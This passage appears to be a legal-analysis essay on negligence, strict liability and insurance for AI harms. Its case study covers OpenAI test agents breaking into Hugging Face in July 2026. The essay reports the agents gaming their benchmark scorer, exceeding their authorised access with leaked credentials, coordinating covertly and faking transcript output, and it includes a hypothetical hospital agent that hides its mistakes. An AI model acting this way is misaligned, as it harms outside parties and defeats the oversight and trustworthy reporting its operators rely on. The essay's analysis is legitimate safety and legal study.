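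A legislature could write a broader rule, but it would have to define which abilities are dangerous enough. Ramakrishnan compares a model that can attack a power grid by itself with models that can only find flaws in sophisticated or simple software, and doubts that there is a clear boundary between them. To draw one, lawmakers would have to weigh the risks and benefits, much as a court does in a negligence case. The balance could shift over time. If many attackers already had such a model, releasing another might help defenders more than it helped attackers.

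The two sides also disagree about how much AI development the law should encourage. Suppose a training run is worth $20 million to its developer but would cause an average of $30 million of harm to outsiders even with every reasonable precaution. A developer that took those precautions would owe nothing under negligence, so it would go ahead. It would cancel the run under strict liability, which seems right if nobody else benefits. But if the run would also produce $25 million of benefits that the developer can't charge for, it would be worth $45 million to society, more than the harm, and the developer would still cancel it under strict liability.

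Weil would correct this with subsidies, but Ramakrishnan doubts anyone could target them well enough. The case for strict liability is strongest if careful developers still impose large risks on outsiders and keep most of the benefits for themselves. If careful developers rarely cause serious harm, negligence law already covers most of the problem.

Neither rule handles very large disasters well, because the developer might go bankrupt or nobody might be left to sue. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* suggests punitive damages, which a court adds to the victim's compensation. A court could use them to make a developer pay for the risk of a disaster when a smaller incident showed how close the disaster had come. Unlike the punitive damages in *Raine*, these would not have to depend on conscious disregard of a danger. But the court would have to estimate the probability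 of a disaster that had never happened.

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) also discusses requiring developers by law to carry liability insurance. Speakers at the Washington event considered a scheme like the Price-Anderson Act's for US nuclear power. They noted that insurers would find AI risks hard to price because the technology changes quickly and different companies' systems may share weaknesses. Insurance works best when customers' accidents are unrelated. If one flaw caused every hospital agent to fail in the same week, the insurer would have to pay all the claims at once.

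### A model's motives as a warning to its developer

A court could also combine the two approaches. The developer would have to pay if it had not taken reasonable care, and the court would use evidence about the model's motives in earlier incidents to decide what the developer should have known. The court could use the same evidence to choose a remedy.

The law on dogs already works somewhat like this. In many US states, an owner is strictly liable for injuries caused by a dangerous tendency he knew or should have known his dog had. In *Collier v. Zambito* (2004), New York's highest court explained that the tendency needn't be ferocious if it puts people at risk. A friendly dog's habit of knocking visitors over can qualify, so a court doesn't have to decide whether the dog meant any harm.

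Suppose the hospital agent postpones an urgent patient in January, and he survives. Investigators rerun the case and report in February that the agent probably favours short operations. The developer does nothing, and another patient dies in June. The second patient's family could use the February report without proving it was correct. They would only have to show that a careful developer would have responded to it by running more tests or requiring a doctor's approval.

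A mistaken finding about the model would do less damage under this approach than if a court relied on it to punish someone. If the February report was wrong, the developer would have paid for some unnecessary tests. The developer would also find it harder to blame its model, because a more alarming report about the agent's motives would leave it less excuse for keeping the agent in charge of the surgical list.

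Evidence of motive could then help the court choose a remedy. If the agent had misread records, the court might order better checks on incoming data. If it had been hiding its mistakes, the court might require outside monitoring or stop the hospital from using the agent until the developer retrained it. The court could consider punitive damages if a senior manager had read the February report and ignored it, because that would be evidence of what a person knew.

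The main weakness is that developers might stop investigating. If a report about an agent's motives can be used against the company that commissioned it, the company may choose not to commission one. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 would help only a little, since it covers repairs made after an accident, and many courts don't extend it to the investigation that led to the repairs. A court could treat the failure to investigate a serious incident as careless. The independent checks that Ramakrishnan recommends would also help.

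Juries might also react badly to words such as "deceived" and "wanted", and punish the company for building something that sounds evil. A judge could reduce this risk by asking experts to describe what the agent tends to do. The jury would learn more from "it reversed the nurse's changes in 40% of reruns" than from "it wanted to get its own way".

None of this helps the first victim of a danger that nobody could have foreseen, because the developer would have had no earlier incident to learn from. That victim would need strict liability or an insurance scheme that pays without proof of fault.

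## The Hugging Face intrusion judged by both standards

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 could have been both unprecedented and foreseeable, because people can foresee some things that have never happened before. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said it "felt very weird and unprecedented", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

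### The break-in

On 7 July, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tests that measures how well AI systems can break into software. Each agent has to attack one program through a specific flaw and retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag, to show it succeeded. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated. KQED wrote in July that the models had instructions to hack, but not to break into another company's servers.

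Many of the tests were impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the main outside account of the incident, reports that about 30–40% of the programs could not be attacked through the intended flaw. Agents given the impossible tests looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave messages for one another in an internal system for installing software. About 1,200 agents then shared more than 70,000 messages and files.

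On 10 July one of the agents found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next day the agents got into the company's servers, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Early on 12 July many stopped running, for reasons the investigators couldn't determine, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

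Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed related to ExploitGym or a similar test, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. About 95% of the attackers were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, running without its usual filters against hacking.

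### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They had the transcripts, about 1,300 in all, and a copy of the agents' message board, and they spoke to nine researchers in some depth. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

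They needed that access because many of the transcripts were millions of tokens (words or word fragments) long. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, although copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had sent Hugging Face a malicious change to its code with a harmless-sounding description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's account didn't make the deception clear. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but couldn't rule out that the model had misled them.

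OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed 30 verbatim passages of the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. It also removed some background on how the main model had been trained and used. The investigators say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that they considered whether their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

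OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident, so the investigators could not run it. This meant they could not repeat the episode with one feature changed or examine the model's internals as it worked. They based their conclusions about the agents' intent on what the agents did and wrote.

### What the agents were after

Hugging Face's investigators, who reconstructed the attack from the agents' actions, thought the agents were looking for test materials and solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could also read the agents' reasoning, concluded that most of the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer.

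By then the agents hardly needed solutions, because within hours of setting up the message board they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper, and they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. They hoped to find clues about this scorer at Hugging Face.

The agents were wrong about the scorer. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have passed simply by submitting the flags they had calculated. The attack was pointless, but intent depends on what an agent believes. Under the guaranteed-outcome test, we ask whether the agents would still have broken in if they had been certain their calculated flags would count. If they wouldn't have, they broke in as a means to passing, and so they intended the break-in.

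The agents' motives were mixed, though. GPT-5.6 Sol examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour:

| Reason for joining that appears in the agent's reasoning | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Getting credentials or shared infrastructure | 66 |
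| Exploring opportunistically | 44 |
| Following an assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Getting the target program reset | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

It judged that about 60 of the agents were mainly after the scorer and about 30 were mainly after solutions or transcripts. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications closely and think the two motives were often hard to tell apart. Most agents had several reasons, so removing one might not have stopped the attack. For example, if OpenAI had told the agents exactly how it would score them, some might still have gone looking for solutions.

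A desire to pass also can't explain why some agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chances, such as ending their run early to send the others information about the scorer. One agent that still had a large budget hesitated, then decided that its chances were probably almost gone and that the sacrifice was rational. These agents may have cared about the group's success, or they may have treated messages from other agents as instructions. One researcher pointed out that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain situations, but the investigation did not cover how that training affected them.

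The evidence about what the agents knew is stronger than the evidence about what they wanted. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task. One noted that its user had authorised it to attack only the target server. Another acknowledged that breaking into outside infrastructure was out of bounds, but decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. The investigators found no agent that concluded hacking Hugging Face was part of the test, although they checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for this. So, unlike the hospital agent, which took "hold" to mean "postpone", these agents do not seem to have misread their instructions.

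If people had done the same things with the same thoughts, a prosecutor would have little trouble showing that they meant to get into Hugging Face's computers and knew they weren't allowed to. It would be harder to show that they wanted to damage anything. One agent discovered that it could restart or delete some of Hugging Face's machines. It decided not to, because of what it called "huge ethical risks", but it kept using the stolen credentials.

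### The agents that held back

The investigators looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began. Over 90% quickly joined in.

At least one agent noticed that another had probably uploaded malicious files to Hugging Face, called this malicious activity and decided to stay away from it. In another case, an agent that had found a way to send emails from a hacked system asked the others whether it should write to the owner of a private dataset. A second agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (tricking people into giving access), and the first agent obeyed. The second agent had itself probably joined the attack on Hugging Face.

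These cases make it hard to say that "the model" intended the attack. Nearly all the agents were copies of one model with similar tasks, yet they didn't all make the same choice. Attributing the intention to the agents that took part is more accurate. The refusal also suggests that the model could recognise the attack as wrong and decline to join it, but one refusal among hundreds of agents might be due to chance.

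None of the agents tried to alert a human. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. Some of them decided it wasn't their task, and others thought they had no way to report what they had seen. If having no way to report was their real reason, giving agents an easy way to contact a person might help, whatever the other agents were trying to do.

It is also unclear how far the attack had a leader. The group had coordinators, but its members were not just tools for carrying out one agent's plan. One agent gave out about 10% of all assignments on the message board while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that could be traced back to it. But this agent mostly organised attempts to fool the scorer, while others coordinated the attack on Hugging Face. In the busiest hour, only a quarter of the agents that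 joined showed signs of following an assignment or a division of labour.

### Falsified transcripts

The agents believed a scorer would read their transcripts, so they tried to falsify them. They found a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contain output that an agent faked.

All the fakes that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests of the technique. They looked for subtler ones and found none, but a good fake would be the hardest to find. Many transcripts were missing some activity for other reasons, such as computer resets, and the investigators estimate that they had records of a little over 90% of what the agents did on the message board. The agents also compromised some of OpenAI's own systems before the company copied the board on 20 July, and might have altered messages on it, though the investigators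 think this is unlikely.

The faking shows that the agents were willing to deceive the scorer, but it makes the transcripts less reliable as a record of what they did. It affects the evidence about their motives less, because that evidence comes mostly from the chain of thought, which the agents showed no interest in altering. One agent wondered whether anyone logged its thoughts. An agent has less reason to disguise its thoughts if it doesn't expect anyone to read them, but the reasons it writes down still may not be the ones that led it to act.

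The agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. The clearest examples the investigators found were misleading labels on malicious material sent to Hugging Face. But GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the searches behind this finding, and it had taken part in the attack, so a court would have to consider whether it was a good judge of other agents' deception.

The investigation also left out three questions that METR had said such investigations should answer: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The question about training matters most for OpenAI's responsibility, because a history of rewarded cheating would have been a warning.

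### The nonprofit's lawsuit

Even if a court accepted that the agents knew they had no permission and broke in anyway, it would still have to connect their state of mind to OpenAI's, because computer-crime laws generally require a person to have intended or known about the access.

A lawsuit may test this. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. Politico's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that LASST accuses the company of violating the state's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, which it describes as a ban on intentionally accessing computers and taking information without authorisation. The Act itself mostly uses the word "knowingly". One of its offences covers anyone who knowingly and without permission causes a computer to be accessed.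 That wording could help LASST, because OpenAI did not enter Hugging Face's computers itself but may have caused its agents to do so.

LASST would still have to show what OpenAI knew. It alleges that the company knew its agents were "running amok" without proper safeguards (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). Even if it did, knowing that agents sometimes get out of control is different from knowing that they are about to enter another company's computers. The court in *Walters*, the ChatGPT defamation case, drew a similar distinction.

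Treating the agents as tools, as in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, might make the access OpenAI's own, but it doesn't solve LASST's problem because nobody at OpenAI is known to have told the agents to enter Hugging Face.

The court may never reach these questions, because LASST was not a victim of the hack. LASST claims it was harmed because it had to divert resources to educating regulators and the public about the incident, according to ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). Hugging Face had indicated it would not take legal action, and LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Politico he had decided somebody should. OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit".

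### California's complaint

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, also in San Francisco. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the filing accuses the company of deficient safety procedures, testing a dangerous product without oversight and misleading the public. These allegations don't depend on what the agents intended, and none has been tested in court.

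California alleges that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and that the company's testing was a public nuisance. For the nuisance claim, the state argues that the potential harm of unsafe testing outweighs its social value, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. A court that accepted this argument would have to weigh costs against risks, much as it would under the Hand formula.

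California also alleges that OpenAI acted "knowingly", which is a claim about its staff's state of mind. The state may therefore argue both that a careful company would have foreseen the attack and that people at OpenAI knew of the danger. Evidence that proves the first claim may not prove the second.

California's complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 incidents. IBTimes UK points out that the larger figure counts cases OpenAI reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. It might include cases where an agent only visited a website it wasn't supposed to visit. The figure would be much more useful with a date and description for each case.

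The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. It also wants a civil penalty of $2,500 from each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, for every violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would come to:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

That is about what OpenAI's models cost the outside investigators in computing credits. On this count of violations, the order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter far more than the fines, though a court might count differently, for instance by treating each misleading statement as a separate violation.

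### What OpenAI could have known by 7 July

To decide whether the attack was foreseeable, a court would look at what OpenAI knew, or should have known, when it started the tests on 7 July. Some of the most damaging facts date from before then but may have become known only later.

| What happened | When | What the public record shows about OpenAI's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Agents used unauthorised message boards during training | From May | OpenAI described this in a talk after the attack. Unclear when it found out |
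| An agent hacked an Australian government health statistics portal (alleged) | June | OpenAI disclosed an intrusion in September. Unclear when it found out |
| An agent gained administrator access to the internal software system | 26 June | OpenAI was fixing the flaw by early July |
| Heavy use by agents caused the system to fail | 4 July | A security investigation began the next day |
| Agents escaped OpenAI's control more than 80 times (alleged) | Dates not public | OpenAI told the attorney general's office before the November lawsuit |
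| An agent escaped again and contacted an outside chatbot (alleged) | 20 September | OpenAI detected it within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours |

The events of early July are the best evidence that OpenAI had a warning. According to Wijk and colleagues, the company paused some evaluations while it dealt with the flaw that had given agents administrator access. On 6 July it replaced the software system with a fresh copy, which erased the messages agents had left there. It approved new experiments on 7 July. The next day, agents were leaving messages in the new copy, which required only the basic permissions needed to install software.

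OpenAI's lawyers could say the company acted carefully, because it found a problem, stopped work and fixed the problem before restarting. California's lawyers could reply that agents that had just broken through one internal barrier were likely to try others, and that OpenAI should have watched them more closely after the restart. Which argument is stronger depends partly on whether anyone at OpenAI had read the agents' messages before the company erased them. If the person who approved the restart had known that agents were secretly helping one another to cheat, California could argue that the decision was reckless. The public record doesn't show who approved it or what they had been told.

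OpenAI had some reason to foresee an escape even without these warnings, because it was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerabilities. If such a model can reach the internet, it may break into a computer it has no permission to enter, which is one of the harms that isolation is meant to prevent. Nobody could have predicted the exact chain of events, in which hundreds of agents organised themselves through a system for installing software and attacked a company that had nothing to do with their test. OpenAI told the public in July that the agents had also exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). But on the approach that asks which risk made the conduct careless, the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable kind of harm.

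Some of California's other evidence is weaker. CBS News reports that Bonta pointed to OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which go back nearly a decade. They show that the company took the general danger seriously, but a warning that criminals might use AI for hacking, for example, is little help in predicting whether a test environment will contain the AI being tested. Bonta also blames a company culture that put growth ahead of safety. That accusation is easy to make after an attack, and a court would need evidence of particular decisions, such as a manager rejecting a safeguard to save time.

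Whether OpenAI took reasonable care is harder to judge. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the company admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. This would be some of the strongest evidence against OpenAI if those researchers had asked for better monitoring before July and managers had refused, but much weaker evidence if they reached that view only after studying the attack. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports a related allegation, that OpenAI kept testing more powerful models despite evidence that its security could not reliably contain them.

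OpenAI has since promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. California and federal courts generally don't let a claimant use such later improvements to prove negligence, so the state would need earlier evidence that these precautions were available and worth their cost in July.

Events after July can't show that the July attack was foreseeable, but they matter more to the court's decision about OpenAI's future conduct. The alleged escape on 20 September came after OpenAI said it had strengthened its security, so California can argue that the company's own fixes are not enough. And since OpenAI has called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", it could hardly claim to be surprised by a second attack of the same kind.

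### "Every major AI lab"

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appears to single out the company "over a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". This claim has some support, since NPR notes that Anthropic and Meta have both said their own systems hacked into places they shouldn't have.

But sharing a failing with the rest of an industry is not a complete defence, as *The T.J. Hooper* showed with tugs and radios. The reply would be more convincing if OpenAI could show that other laboratories had used better safeguards and still lost control of their agents, since that would suggest that reasonable care doesn't prevent such incidents.

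The argument could also hurt OpenAI. If every major laboratory had identified the problem before July, a careful one should have expected it, but if they identified it only afterwards, OpenAI can argue that it had no warning from the rest of the industry. OpenAI would have to be precise about when the others found out. It would also be unwise for the company to argue that the agents acted on their own, because California's AB 316 rules out that defence in civil cases.

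OpenAI denies that it has obstructed the state's investigation. The company says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times and has found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). California says in its complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted communications (The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*).

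### What each standard still needs

The three questions from the hospital case apply here too, and the public record answers some of them better than others:

| Question | What the standard requires | What the public record shows | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What were the agents aiming at? (subjective) | Evidence of what they wanted and knew | Many knew that the attack was outside their task. Most seem to have wanted to fool the scorer | Reruns of the main model, its internals and how training produced the behaviour |
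| What did people at OpenAI know or want? (subjective) | Evidence of what particular people knew or intended | The company knew by early July that agents had gained administrator access. Nothing public suggests that anyone wanted the attack | Internal messages, the reasons for the restart and the date on which OpenAI discovered each earlier incident |
| What would a reasonable designer have foreseen and done? (objective) | A foreseeable kind of harm and a precaution worth taking | OpenAI was testing hacking ability, had just had a security failure and later admitted gaps in monitoring | The cost of better safeguards, what other laboratories did and what OpenAI's researchers had asked for before July |

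Discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side has to hand over evidence, could fill many of these gaps. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that it might produce a fuller account of what happened. But the two sides could settle before then. By mid-November, no court had ruled on California's claims. Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the incident.

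Lawyers could ask for the deactivated model as well as the emails. If a judge allowed it, experts could run the model in a sealed copy of the July test with a simulated Hugging Face. They could tell half the agents that any correct flag would pass and that nobody would check how they had found it. If fooling the scorer was the agents' main reason for breaking in, far fewer agents in that half than in the other should try to break in.
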